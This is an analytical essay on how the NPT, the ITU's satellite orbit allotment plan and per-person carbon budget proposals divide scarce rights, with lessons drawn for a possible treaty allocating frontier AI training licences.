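The NPT's negotiators avoided a race to qualify by choosing a cutoff date that fell eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature. If they had chosen 1 January 1975, India's 1974 test would have made it the sixth nuclear-weapon state.

Setting a treaty's cutoff date in the past prevents a race to qualify for that treaty, but it also gives governments a reason to acquire the next dangerous technology before negotiations begin. This is already a problem for AI, because people have discussed treaties publicly for years, and governments have had time to build data centres first.

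The cut-off date would also determine nearly the whole list of licence holders. By Epoch AI's dating, a treaty that recognised states whose companies had trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP before January 2025 would have recognised no states. A cut-off two months later would have included the home state of the first developer to train one. Each government would argue for a date that included its own companies but excluded its rivals'.

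Once negotiators have fixed a date, they have to decide what to do about a country that acquires the technology later. For about thirty years, the United States refused nuclear trade with countries outside the NPT. Tannenwald's *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* describes how the United States made an exception for India. In 2005 President George W. Bush agreed to trade if India put its civilian reactors under safeguards, and India kept its weapons and its freedom to build more. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export controls, approved the exception, although its members had founded the group largely in response to India's first nuclear test. Pakistan asked for the same treatment, didn't get it, and then blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of material for bombs, citing the exception for India.

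Refusing to deal with latecomers leaves nuclear powers outside the rules, but making an exception for them shows others that defiance can be rewarded. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the Arms Control Association's *South Asia and the Future of Nuclear Nonproliferation* warned that other nations might follow them if the two programmes were not eventually reversed. The exception made for India has not started a rush, perhaps because few countries are as large or as useful an ally.

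### From a temporary lead to a permanent status

The original treaty left open how long the inequality would last. Article X called for a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for a fixed period. This gave non-nuclear states some leverage, because they could refuse a long extension if the five nuclear states had not disarmed.

They used this leverage in 1995. Egypt, Syria and other Arab states would not accept a permanent treaty unless the conference dealt with Israel, which had not joined and they suspected of having nuclear weapons. The conference passed a resolution calling on every state in the Middle East to join, and on 11 May it extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. Israel still has not joined. According to Tannenwald, an Egyptian ambassador later said that countries in the region felt they had been "tricked into giving concessions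 for promises that never materialized".

The treaty was extended indefinitely in 1995, so the non-nuclear states can no longer use its extension as a bargaining tool. They also can't amend it by majority vote alone, because Article VIII requires all five nuclear-weapon states to agree. Tannenwald argues that people can accept unequal rules when there is a principled basis for them, which in this treaty was that the inequality would be temporary. She says that without progress towards disarmament, a regime meant to transform the world becomes one for managing the status quo in the interests of the nuclear powers.

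The promise of peaceful technology has also shrunk. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it for bombs, so the United States has pressed other countries to buy fuel instead of making it. The United Arab Emirates agreed in 2009 to give up enrichment. South Korea resisted, pointing out that the United States allowed enrichment in Japan. There are sound safety reasons for limiting enrichment, but non-nuclear states had understood Article IV as what they got in return for giving up the bomb, and many saw the new limits as a second concession with nothing new in return.

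An AI treaty could avoid some of this by making training licences expire, for example every five years, unless a majority of members renewed them. The excluded states would then keep the leverage that non-nuclear states lost in 1995. But the leading states would be less willing to sign, which is the problem the capability rule was meant to solve.

### "Nuclear apartheid"

India called for a ban on nuclear tests in 1954 and for a non-discriminatory treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1965. It refused to sign the NPT in 1968. In May 1998 it tested five nuclear devices, and a few months later Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, published the best-known statement of its case, *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998). Singh argues that every nation's security counts equally, so the only acceptable arrangements are that nobody has nuclear weapons or that every nation has a right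 to equal security.

He argues largely by asking the five why India's weapons would make the world more dangerous if theirs make it safer, and why deterrence would fail in Asia if it works in Europe. He adds that other countries' nuclear weapons also protect American allies such as Japan and the members of NATO, which leaves only Africa and southern Asia without protection. India had fought a war with China in 1962, China had tested a bomb two years later, and India had sought international guarantees without getting any.

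The word "apartheid" also implies that the treaty sorts countries into classes and that a country can do nothing afterwards to move into the higher one. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the 1995 conference, used the same phrase in his memoirs.

Some people in the region did not believe that India was acting on principle. A critic in Himal Southasian wrote that India's security had improved in the decade before the tests, and that India had long called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent". Singh's argument could still be right even if the government had other motives, and it would support any excluded country with a powerful nuclear rival and no protector.

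The main reply is that unequal restraint can leave the restrained countries safer. Suppose a country and its three rivals could all build a bomb. Without a treaty, all four may do so, leaving the country facing three armed rivals. With a treaty, none of the four has a bomb, and inspectors can tell the country whether a neighbour is cheating. The five great powers are armed in both cases. The treaty still benefits such a country even if the five never disarm, because its main benefit is the restraint of the country's neighbours.

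The reply fits Argentina and Brazil, which both gave up suspected weapons programmes and eventually joined the treaty. It fits India less well, because China, one of India's rivals, was among the five states that the treaty allowed to keep nuclear weapons. Even so, India's 1998 tests did not simply make it safer, since Pakistan carried out its own within three weeks.

Ukraine is a harder case. In 1994 it agreed to return the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia, in exchange for assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States that they would respect its borders. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in 2022. Nye (2022) still thinks that all countries gain more in the long run from a strong non-proliferation regime than from having their own arsenals. He may be right about countries in general, but a government that has watched Ukraine will want to know what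 happens to it if a licence holder breaks a promise.

The reply also compares the NPT only with having no treaty. In Pogge's view, a treaty must be compared with other feasible treaties. By that standard, the non-nuclear states could still complain if a treaty with deadlines for steps towards disarmament would have kept them as safe as the NPT does, with less inequality. It is uncertain whether the five nuclear-weapon states would ever have signed such a treaty.

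### Who joined, who stayed out and who left

The treaty has 191 parties. The states outside it are India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan, which became independent only in 2011. According to the IAEA, four states voted against the treaty in the UN General Assembly in 1968 and 21 abstained, including France, Brazil and India. All of those 25 except India have since joined.

France and China did not join the treaty until 1992, but they still qualified as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded bombs before 1967, as the treaty's definition requires. South Africa destroyed its weapons and joined in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

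North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003. Article X lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea had used its membership to disguise a weapons programme, as Nye points out, and it tested a bomb in 2006. The count of 191 members still includes it, because the other members have never settled whether its withdrawal was valid. A state could similarly join an AI treaty, accept chips and training for its engineers, and then leave with both. Negotiators could require a departing state to return the chips, but it would keep what its engineers had learned.

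Many of those 191 governments still think the rules are unfair. Tannenwald finds that non-nuclear states stay in the treaty but resist stricter inspections and tighter rules on withdrawal, because the extra burden would fall mostly on them. She disagrees with people who conclude that complaints about fairness make little difference and that governments decide about nuclear weapons on grounds of security. Much of her evidence comes from speeches by diplomats, who have an incentive to cite fairness when their real concern is cost or trade, and she accepts that such motives also play a part. Still, a country that only wanted to avoid expense could say so, and the complaint also comes from states that have shown no interest in building a bomb.

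### The 2017 ban and the 2026 Review Conference

Frustration over Article VI led a group of non-nuclear states to negotiate the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which UN members adopted in 2017 and which entered into force in 2021. It bans making, having, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, with no exception for the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, so every state has an equal allocation of zero. According to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026), it has 75 parties and another 26 signatories.

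None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, so it has not removed any warheads. Its supporters hope it will stigmatize nuclear weapons over time, as earlier treaties did with chemical weapons. So far, the treaty is stronger evidence that many governments reject the NPT's inequality than that a ban can end it.

Members of the NPT normally meet every five years to review the treaty. The eleventh Review Conference closed in May 2026 after four weeks without a final document. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also ended without one. The immediate dispute was over Iran, which had been at war with the United States and Israel earlier in the year. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), members could not agree on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear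 weapons. The United States accused Iran of holding the conference hostage, and Iran replied that two nuclear powers had attacked a country without nuclear weapons.

Observers disagree about how much the five nuclear-weapon states are to blame. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) blames a deadlock over a single regional issue. *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (Chatham House, 2026) also points to the five states' resistance to serious discussion of disarmament.

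The conference drafts support Chatham House. An early version included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean possessing nuclear weapons indefinitely. By the fourth version, that principle had been removed, along with criticism of states that were modernising or enlarging their arsenals. The conference's failure did not change any member's legal duties, and the next conference will take place in 2031. But if the five nuclear-weapon states will not accept a sentence saying their status is temporary, the other members have little reason to believe that it is.

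### Where AI differs

Members of an AI treaty could withhold the chips needed to train AI more easily than NPT members can withhold the goods needed to make a bomb. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reports that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Several writers have proposed an NPT for AI chips for this reason.

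Governments built all the nuclear arsenals, but private companies develop frontier AI, and they can move abroad. If the United States held a licence because of what one company had achieved, and that company moved to Canada, the treaty would have to specify whether the United States kept the licence. If the United States kept it, it would have a right based on someone else's capability.

A lead in AI also lasts much less time. A bomb design from 1967 would still destroy a city, so the list of nuclear-weapon states has stayed meaningful for almost sixty years. Competitors often match a leading AI model within months, so a list based on who led in a particular year could soon include countries that had fallen behind and leave out countries with better developers. AI capability is also harder to establish, because instruments around the world can detect a nuclear explosion but not a secret training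 run.

The nuclear and AI cases differ most in what excluded states give up. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that a country can run reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, and that the United States has arrangements of this kind with nearly 50 countries. A non-nuclear state can therefore have nuclear power without nuclear weapons. In AI, the training run that produces dangerous abilities also produces the model that could help with medicine, software and teaching, so there is no separate civilian version that every state could keep. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that the nuclear comparison distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

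A state excluded from developing frontier AI could still use finished models, and access to them would be the equivalent of reactor fuel. But the state would be giving up an industry as well as a weapon, so it would probably want a firmer promise than Article IV, with amounts, dates and a penalty for any supplier that cuts off service.

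## Equal shares per state: satellite orbits and radio frequencies

The NPT gave most states no share of the weapons it regulates. Governments adopted a rule in 1988 that gives every state a share of the orbits and frequencies used by communications satellites, including states that cannot build or launch a satellite. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio use, applies this rule to a small part of the radio spectrum. In most other bands it still recognises the claim of whoever files first, so the two rules can be compared.

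### Why positions are scarce

A satellite about 36,000 km above the equator circles the earth once a day, so from the ground it seems to stand still. A dish can point at it for years without moving. Only one ring around the earth, called geostationary orbit, has this property.

Radio interference limits the number of satellites in the ring more than physical space does. Operators can hold a satellite within about 0.1° of its assigned longitude, so 1,800 satellites could sit 0.2° apart without colliding. But a dish also picks up signals from satellites close to the one it points at, so satellites using the same frequencies need wider spacing. Van Fossen (1999), in *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga's Satellite Venture*, assumes they stay 2° apart and puts the number of positions at 180. Some positions are worth far more than others, since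 a satellite above the Atlantic cannot serve Japan.

### First come, first served

Under the ITU's original system, a government files a planned satellite's position, frequencies and coverage. Companies file through a government. The government then negotiates with those that filed earlier and whose satellites might suffer interference, a step known as coordination. After coordination, the ITU enters the satellite in its Master Register, and later applicants have to protect it from interference.

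This system gives positions to people who want to use them, and nobody has to predict which countries will need satellites. But it favours countries that were rich early. Van Fossen wrote in 1999 that American-owned satellites occupied almost half of the positions.

It also encourages governments to file for satellites they may never build. When van Fossen wrote, filing was free and governments did not have to show they could pay for a satellite. Oberst (2002), in *Equitable Access To Space*, describes a "flood" of such "paper satellite" filings, which the ITU's procedures could not keep up with.

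### From Bogotá to Geneva

On 3 December 1976, seven equatorial countries (Colombia, Congo, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire) signed a declaration in Bogotá, and Brazil signed as an observer. The *Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries* (1976, copy held by JAXA) treats the geostationary orbit as a natural resource tied to the territory below it. Each country claimed sovereignty over the segment above its land and sea. According to *SPS International Agreements*, a study of the law on solar power satellites, the equatorial states told a 1977 radio conference that nobody could place a satellite in those segments without their permission.

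The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming any part of outer space. Colombia argued that "outer space" in the treaty did not include the geostationary orbit, but it persuaded few governments beyond the other equatorial states that claimed parts of the orbit. In a 2015 statement published by the ITU, 17 states, including the United States, Germany and Japan, repeated that they could not recognise such claims.

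The declaration would have divided the orbit unequally. Colombia would have owned a piece of it, while Mali and Nepal, which are just as poor but not on the equator, would have owned nothing. Many developing countries still shared the signatories' worry that the best positions would be gone before they could afford a satellite.

Governments discussed that worry at a conference in Geneva that met in 1985 and 1988. States without satellites wanted guaranteed positions, but those with satellites objected that a fixed plan would leave positions empty. The governments compromised by guaranteeing shares in frequency bands that satellite operators had hardly begun to use and leaving the busiest bands under the old system.

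### The allotment plan

The plan appears in ITU's *Appendix 30B (Rev.WRC-15)*, whose stated aim is to "guarantee in practice, for all countries, equitable access" to the orbit. Each allotment consists of an orbital position, a service area covering the country's territory, and 800 MHz of spectrum in each direction. The satellite transmits in one block of 300 MHz and two of 250 MHz, and receives in one block of 300 MHz and one of 500 MHz.

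India, Tonga, Tuvalu and Nauru have one orbital position each. China has two for the mainland, and Brazil, Canada and Russia have three each, largely because one beam does not cover a very large country well. The plan therefore equalises national coverage more than the number of positions.

There is room for every country because each one's beams are restricted to its national territory. Brunei's position at 157.3° east and Tuvalu's at 158° are only 0.7° apart, compared with the usual 2°. They can use the same frequencies because their beams point at places thousands of kilometres apart. The planners aimed to keep each country's signal at least 21 decibels above the total interference, or about 126 times as strong.

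A government that wants to use its allotment notifies the ITU two to eight years before the satellite is due to start operating. If the satellite is not operating within eight years of the notice, the ITU cancels the entry and returns the allotment to the plan under the country's name. Unlike the NPT, the ITU system also has a route for latecomers. A state that joins the ITU later can request an allotment, and the ITU handles its request ahead of applications it has not yet begun to examine.

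### Shares that few states used

Few states have used their allotments. According to ITU (2023), 35 years after the conference, only nine entries in the lower pair of bands were marked as converted for use. Six were French, covering France and its overseas territories from one position, and the other three belonged to Bulgaria, Israel and Romania. Sudan's two entries were marked as converted in the 2015 edition of the plan but were back among the unused allotments by 2023, presumably because no satellite had followed.

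A reserved position is a form of insurance, which can be worth having even if it is rarely used, so low use does not show that the plan failed. The bands have also been used for other satellites, because any state can apply to run additional ones in them if it protects other states' allotments. But for a country that cannot raise the money for a satellite, a reserved position removes only one of the obstacles. That country could usually get service sooner by renting capacity on someone else's satellite.

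The protection has also weakened in places. When a new satellite would interfere with a country's allotment, that country has four months to respond. If it does not, the applicant can ask the ITU to send a reminder, and after another 30 days of silence the ITU treats the country as having agreed. A small ministry with no satellite engineers can easily miss such a reminder.

By 2023, seven allotments in the lower bands, including those of Barbados, the Maldives and Mongolia, had lost protection through this kind of implicit agreement. At the worst-affected point in Barbados, the calculated interference was more than twice as strong as the signal. Most other allotments in those bands were still in good condition.

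The ITU's separate plan for satellite television fared worse. In 2000, Uganda's share had a few decibels more protection from interference than it needed, but by 2023 it had about 22 decibels too little. Meanwhile, Luxembourg, home to a large satellite company, had 14 additional networks listed for the same service, and no country in sub-Saharan Africa had any.

Governments agreed on a remedy in 2019. The ITU identified 55 states that could apply for a replacement, 45 applied, and 41 had new entries on the list by April 2023. Uganda's new position is much better than its old one, though still below the full standard in places. The repair suggests that equal shares have to be maintained, partly by helping their holders defend them.

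### Tonga's sixteen positions

Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people, used the first-come system far more than its allotment. Mats Nilson, an American and former chief strategic planner at Intelsat, the satellite organisation owned by governments, began lobbying the king in 1987. The company Tongasat was registered in 1989, and in March 1990 Tonga filed for 16 orbital positions, almost 9% of van Fossen's total of 180. Tongasat hoped to rent each to satellite operators for about $2 million a year. Nilson expected the scheme to raise government revenue by about a quarter.

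Tonga's guaranteed allotment could not have supported this business because it covered only Tonga, whereas the 16 positions could together reach at least two-thirds of the world's population. Intelsat protested that Tonga was storing positions for speculation, and in June 1991 Tonga agreed to keep six and give up the others. It later added three more, which made it the sixth-largest claimant in the world.

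Tongasat found customers, starting with a company that placed old Russian satellites in Tonga's positions. Capacity there cost as little as $700,000 a year per transponder (a satellite's relay channel), less than half the usual price. Tonga had more trouble enforcing its claims. In 1992 an Indonesian company moved a satellite into Tonga's position at 134° east, roughly above Indonesian New Guinea, in a segment of the orbit that Indonesia had claimed in Bogotá. The two governments agreed to share the position, disagreed about how long the agreement lasted, and eventually adjusted their satellites so that both could stay. In 1994 a Chinese satellite arrived too close to another of Tonga's positions. It then moved to a third Tongan position, and its owners began paying Tonga fees.

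It is unclear how much ordinary Tongans gained. The king's daughter owned 60% of Tongasat by 1994, and in 1998 the company could not say how much money the government had received. Pogge's objection to the resource privilege applies to these rents too. The leases also gave a customer influence over Tonga's foreign policy. Tonga switched diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to China in November 1998, and van Fossen says a major factor was China's promise to help Tonga earn money from its orbital positions.

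States can lose first-come orbital positions that they leave empty, which rewards token use. Satellite Today's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003) reports that Tonga moved an old satellite to 70° east and that sceptics suspected it was only there to save the position. Tonga's filing business continued after that satellite was gone, and in October 2023 SpaceX filed through Tonga for a network of 29,988 satellites, according to de Selding's *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network, using Kingdom of Tonga as regulatory home* (2023).

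### Low orbits and the 2027 conference

SpaceX's Starlink satellites fly a few hundred kilometres up and cross the sky in minutes, so a network needs hundreds or thousands of them for continuous service. Because no satellite stays above one country, the ITU cannot give each state its own position. Frequencies are still limited, and a network that files early has priority over those that file later.

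At the 2023 World Radiocommunication Conference, China and a group of former Soviet states sought rules for fair access to low orbits. Their merged text, in APT's *Draft New Resolution* (WRC-23), would also have started work on requiring satellite networks to get a government's explicit agreement before including its territory in their service areas. The conference did not put equitable use of low orbits on the agenda for 2027. It referred the subject to ITU study groups instead, according to Transfinite's *WRC 2027 Agenda Item Details*.

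Two items on the 2027 agenda cover parts of the dispute. Item 1.5 concerns unauthorised ground terminals on these networks and the networks' service areas. PolicyTracker's *New research notes added to WRC-27 dossier* calls it probably the most contentious of the fixed-satellite items. Item 1.6 concerns equitable access to four bands between 37.5 and 51.4 GHz, totalling 10 GHz. Mchunu (2025), in *WRC-27 agenda item 1.6 Equitable access to FSS in Q/V bands*, notes that the studies must consider developing countries' specific needs. Few satellites use these bands yet, so governments could reserve shares in them before anyone has much to lose, as they did in 1988.

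Companies also appeal to fairness. In Altagrove's *ITU WRC-27 its agenda heavily laden with space issues risks setting aside*, a lawyer for Viasat describes limits on the combined power of low-orbit networks as an "equitable-sharing" issue. Viasat runs geostationary satellites, which those limits protect from interference.

### Equal states and unequal citizens

The plan treats sovereign states as equals, and a small state does not have to prove that it deserves its orbital position. But the shares per person are very unequal. Nauru's 800 MHz comes to about 67,000 hertz per inhabitant, roughly 120,000 times India's figure of about half a hertz.

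This inequality matters less for television than for telephone calls or internet access. A broadcast needs the same frequencies whether it reaches a thousand viewers or a billion, but a billion callers need far more capacity than a thousand. India can file for more satellites under the first-come system, which reduces the inequality. If equal shares covered the whole spectrum, India would have a strong case for leaving.

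When a state splits up, its successors have more allotments between them than it had. Czechia and Slovakia have one each, while Czechoslovakia would have needed only one in total. In orbit, this takes little away from other countries, since two narrow beams can replace one wider beam.

### What would carry over to AI licences

The most useful feature for an AI treaty to copy is an option that does not expire. The treaty could reserve part of its training budget for states that do not yet train frontier models, much as seabed mining rules reserve areas for developing countries. Other developers could use the reserve until those states were ready. This would be easier than lending an orbital position, because a training run ends within months, while a satellite can occupy its position for 15 years or more.

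The treaty should not take away shares that holders leave unused. An unused orbital position is wasted, but an unused training share slows AI development, which may be one of the regime's aims. A deadline for using shares could lead states to train models merely to keep their rights, as sceptics thought Tonga was doing with its old satellite. A state also should not lose protection because it failed to answer a letter.

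Tonga's leases show that a state with no satellite industry can earn money from an entitlement, and that companies will look for a cheap and undemanding government to file through. A badly placed satellite disrupts other signals, but its operator can usually move it. An AI developer that chose its sponsoring state for lax supervision could do much more harm, so any safety test for buyers of development rights would have to cover that state too.

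Equal division transfers poorly to frontier AI because a state can't train a frontier model with a fraction of a training run, whereas it can place a complete satellite in a single orbital position. If negotiators reserved two of the twenty runs for about 190 states, each state would get about a hundredth of a run, and they would have to pool their shares or take turns. The planners in Geneva could fit more countries into the same orbit by pointing narrow beams at different places, but negotiators dividing a fixed training budget would have no similar way to accommodate more states.

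## Population: per-person shares of the carbon budget

The satellite plan gives each inhabitant of Nauru about 120,000 times as much radio spectrum as each inhabitant of India. A rule that counted people instead of states would close that gap, and diplomats and philosophers have debated such a rule for greenhouse gases since about 1990. It would divide the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming passes a chosen limit. *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (Kulionis, Froemelt and Pfister, 2021) puts the budget at 395 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards for a 50% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C.

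An equal division would have given everyone alive in 2020 a one-time share of about 50 tonnes. Americans were emitting roughly 15 tonnes a year each, people in China about 7 and people in India about 2. At those rates, an American's share would have lasted a little over three years, a Chinese person's about seven and an Indian's about 25.

### Equal shares of a common sink

The Indian environmentalists Agarwal and Narain (1991) made the best-known early case for equal per-person shares in *Global Warming in an Unequal World*. They were answering the World Resources Institute (WRI), an American research group that had ranked India as the fifth-largest contributor of greenhouse gases. Oceans, forests and soils absorbed more than half of the carbon dioxide that people emitted each year, and WRI had credited each country with a share of this absorption in proportion to its emissions. The United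 States therefore got credit for 2,519 million tonnes and India for 604 million, although India had 3.4 times as many people.

Agarwal and Narain called this "environmental colonialism" and divided the sinks by population instead, which would give India about 2,830 million tonnes and the United States about 830 million. They then gave the high emitters the shares that low emitters had not used. The table compares the two methods, counting all the greenhouse gases in their study.

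| Country | Share of world population | Share of the build-up, sinks credited by emissions | Share of the build-up, sinks divided per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.7% | 17% | 27% |
| China | 21.5% | 6.4% | 0.6% |
| India | 16.2% | 3.9% | 0.01% |

Both methods use the same emissions data. WRI's method is a form of grandfathering because it gives more of the sink to countries that emit more. WRI also treated one exceptional year of forest clearance in Brazil as typical. When Agarwal and Narain replaced it with a ten-year average, Brazil's share of the build-up fell from 18% to 4%.

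They wanted the shares to be tradable. Their totals imply a price of $15 per tonne of carbon, at which India would have earned $8.3 billion a year and the United States would have paid $6.3 billion. The United States would also have paid $38.3 billion in fines to a global climate fund for emissions beyond what the sinks could absorb.

*Must a Just Distribution of Emissions Shares Respect Territorial Claims* (Mathie 2022) summarises the moral premise of per-person shares as the claim that emitting uses up a resource to which nobody has a stronger claim than anyone else. Forests complicate this premise because they absorb carbon but stand on the territory of particular states. Agarwal and Narain thought that ideally each country would get credit for its own forests and soils, and only the oceans and the air would count as common property.

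Dividing the carbon budget by population no longer favours the countries it favoured in 1991. China now emits more than its share, so it would have to buy permits.

### Contraction and convergence

Rich countries could not have moved to equal shares overnight without shutting down much of their industry. In the early 1990s the Global Commons Institute, a British campaign group led by Aubrey Meyer, proposed a gradual route called contraction and convergence. The world total shrinks every year (contraction), while national shares move from current emissions towards equal amounts per person by an agreed date (convergence). Wittmann (2021), in *Resource Sharing Models*, gives the formula for country *i* in year *t*:

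*Eᵢ(t)* = [(1 − *C*) × *Eᵢ(t−1)*/*E(t−1)* + *C* × *Pᵢ*/*P*] × *E(t)*

Here *E(t)* is the world cap, *Eᵢ(t−1)*/*E(t−1)* is the country's share of emissions in the previous year, and *Pᵢ*/*P* is its share of world population. The weight *C* rises from about 0 at the start to 1 at the convergence date.

A hypothetical rich country has 20% of the world's people and 60% of its emissions. The cap halves over five years, and *C* rises in equal steps.

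| Year | World cap | Weight on population | Rich country | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 90 | 0.2 | 47 | 43 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.4 | 31 | 49 |
| 3 | 70 | 0.6 | 19 | 51 |
| 4 | 60 | 0.8 | 13 | 47 |
| 5 | 50 | 1 | 10 | 40 |

The rich country gets 34% of all the permits for the five years, though it has only 20% of the population. Everyone else's allocation rises briefly, then returns to its starting level. The path of *C* is also negotiable. Meyer suggested a curve that keeps the weight on population low until near the end, and thought one version of it struck an even balance. In this example, that version would raise the rich country's total to 46%. Two governments could therefore agree on equal shares in principle and still disagree over a large share of the permits.

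India promoted the proposal, and official advisers in Germany and Britain viewed it favourably, according to the Australian climate review reproduced in *C&C in Garnaut Report*. Bodansky and Chou surveyed more than forty plans for a new climate agreement in 2004, and about a quarter distributed emission rights per person. But EcoEquity's *The Pew Climate Equity Conference* (2001) describes the argument over equal rights as a central but often unacknowledged part of the deadlock in the climate talks.

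### The isolation objection

Simon Caney's thought experiment about two separate economies supports equality across borders, but he rejects equal emission rights. In *Just Emissions* (2012), he argues that egalitarians care about a person's whole package of goods and have no reason to equalise each item in it. Someone with fewer emission permits may have more income, better health care or cheaper solar power.

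Caney argues that common ownership does not set the atmosphere apart, because fish stocks on the high seas, seabed minerals, satellite orbits and radio frequencies are common resources too. If people have equal claims to these resources, each person should get an equal share of their combined value. Nauru's large allotment of spectrum could then count against its share of emissions.

Caney accepts that some goods should be distributed by their own rule. A citizen can't be given money instead of a vote, because an equal vote expresses equal status. He doesn't think the ability to emit expresses anything similar. Governments also give food vouchers instead of cash when they doubt that parents will spend the money on their children, but Caney treats this as a point about policy design. It would in any case support giving people energy rather than emission rights, since energy could come from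 a dam or a wind farm.

A more practical defence is that climate negotiators can't settle every injustice and should divide only the carbon budget. Caney replies that climate talks already cover money and technology, including a pledge of $100 billion a year from developed countries. Large developing countries have also refused to discuss emissions separately from their need to develop.

His objection is sound as an account of what people are ultimately owed, but it does not favour rich countries. Indians have less than Americans of most other goods, so considering all goods together would tend to give Indians more than an equal share of permits, or the same value in another form. Peter Singer defends equal shares as a simple compromise, given that other goods will not be equalised.

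### Necessities, luxuries and what states will accept

Henry Shue's "Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions" (1993) distinguishes emissions by what they are for. Agarwal and Narain had already asked whether anyone could equate the methane from a subsistence farmer's rice field with the exhaust of a large American car. Shue argues that it is unfair to make poor people give up necessities so that rich people can keep luxuries. He would guarantee everyone enough emissions for a decent minimum and, as Caney notes, make some of these rights impossible to sell, so that a government could not sell the emissions its people need for cooking.

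Equal shares don't guarantee that minimum, because needs differ. People who live in cold climates or depend on medical equipment need more energy than average. Shue also points out that people need emissions only because their societies have not built cleaner sources of energy. An article from the Carnegie Council (2007) concludes that nobody should recognise a human right to pollute, even for subsistence.

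David Miller shares Caney's doubt about equalising a single good. His idea of national responsibility raises another problem for per-person shares, because a nation whose policies had slowed its population growth would get less than one that had let its population grow.

Eric Posner and David Weisbach, two American law professors, object in *Climate Change Justice* (2010) that equal shares ignore how much warming will hurt each country. A poor state losing its coast would get the same amount per person as a poor state that warming barely affects. They also think a treaty is feasible only if it makes every state better off than it would be without one, judged "by its own lights", as Posner puts it in *Response to Simon Caney on feasibility and climate change justice*. The United States would probably have judged that Agarwal and Narain's scheme failed this test.

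A fair treaty may fail because a state refuses to pay, but that refusal doesn't make an unfair alternative just. The test's result also depends on the treaty's other terms, because a state that loses on permits can gain on trade or security.

### Counting future people

If shares follow population, a government gets more permits as its population grows. A critic quoted in India Environment Portal's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming* said this made Agarwal and Narain's method convenient for developing countries, whose share would keep rising.

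Few governments seem likely to encourage births for this reason, since India's $8.3 billion came to about $10 per Indian a year, far less than the cost of raising a child. The greater effect would be on countries with shrinking populations, which would lose permits every year to countries with growing ones.

Negotiators can prevent both by fixing the population figures at a base year. But if Nigeria's population doubled after the count, each Nigerian would have half the intended share, and the rule would no longer treat people equally. A compromise would be to count population growth only up to a date too soon for governments to influence that growth much.

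### Claims from past use

Few philosophers defend grandfathering, although governments often use it. In its simplest form, each emitter is allowed to emit a fixed fraction of its past emissions, such as 90%.

In "A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights" (2011), Luc Bovens adapts John Locke's theory of property. Locke held that people who clear and farm unowned land can come to own it if they leave enough land of equal quality for others. Countries that industrialised early used the atmosphere when there seemed to be plenty of room in it, and built power stations, towns and roads that depended on using it. Bovens thinks this gives past users some claim when the room runs out.

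Locke allowed people to claim a shared resource only if they left enough for others. Early emitters no longer meet that condition once the carbon sink is nearly full, and it is unclear why their claim should survive. They also can't plead ignorance for emissions after about 1990, when governments had clear scientific warnings.

Carl Knight argues in "Moderate Emissions Grandfathering" (2014) that past emissions can strengthen a claim to emit, especially between countries that are equally rich. He bases this on the burden of cutting emissions, not on ownership. People in high-emitting countries usually have to give up more to reach any given level, as a commuter in a suburb without buses does compared with someone who already takes the train. Such sacrifices count under theories of justice based on welfare, equality or a decent minimum.

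This is the better argument, but it supports helping countries through a transition more than giving them a lasting share. The costs shrink as people replace their cars and power stations, and money could cover some of them. Allocating permits by past emissions also penalises a country that cut its emissions early, since it would get fewer permits than an equally rich neighbour that had waited. Contraction and convergence already gives past use some weight and then phases it out.

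### Kyoto and Paris

Governments never adopted equal shares. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set targets only for industrialised countries and measured most of them against emissions in 1990. The European Union was to cut its emissions by 8%, the United States by 7% and Japan by 6%, while Australia could increase its own by 8%. These targets grandfathered rich countries' past emissions, with small adjustments. Developing countries had no limits, partly because they had contributed less to the problem and had more urgent needs.

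The US Senate had rejected that exemption before the negotiators finished. In July 1997 it voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against signing any agreement that set commitments for the United States but not for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate for approval.

The 2015 Paris Agreement has no formula for national shares. Each country writes its own pledge and may explain why it considers the pledge fair, so it can pick a principle that suits it. Nearly every state joined, but the pledges together fall short of the agreement's temperature goals. An AI treaty built the same way would have no fixed budget, because each state would announce how much frontier training it intended to allow.

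### From emissions to AI

The argument for equal emission rights depends on two facts. Nobody made the atmosphere, and everyone needs energy, which for most people still means producing emissions. Permission to train frontier AI may also count as a common resource, but people don't need to train a model to meet basic needs such as cooking and heating. A patient or a farmer may need to use a model, but someone else can train it.

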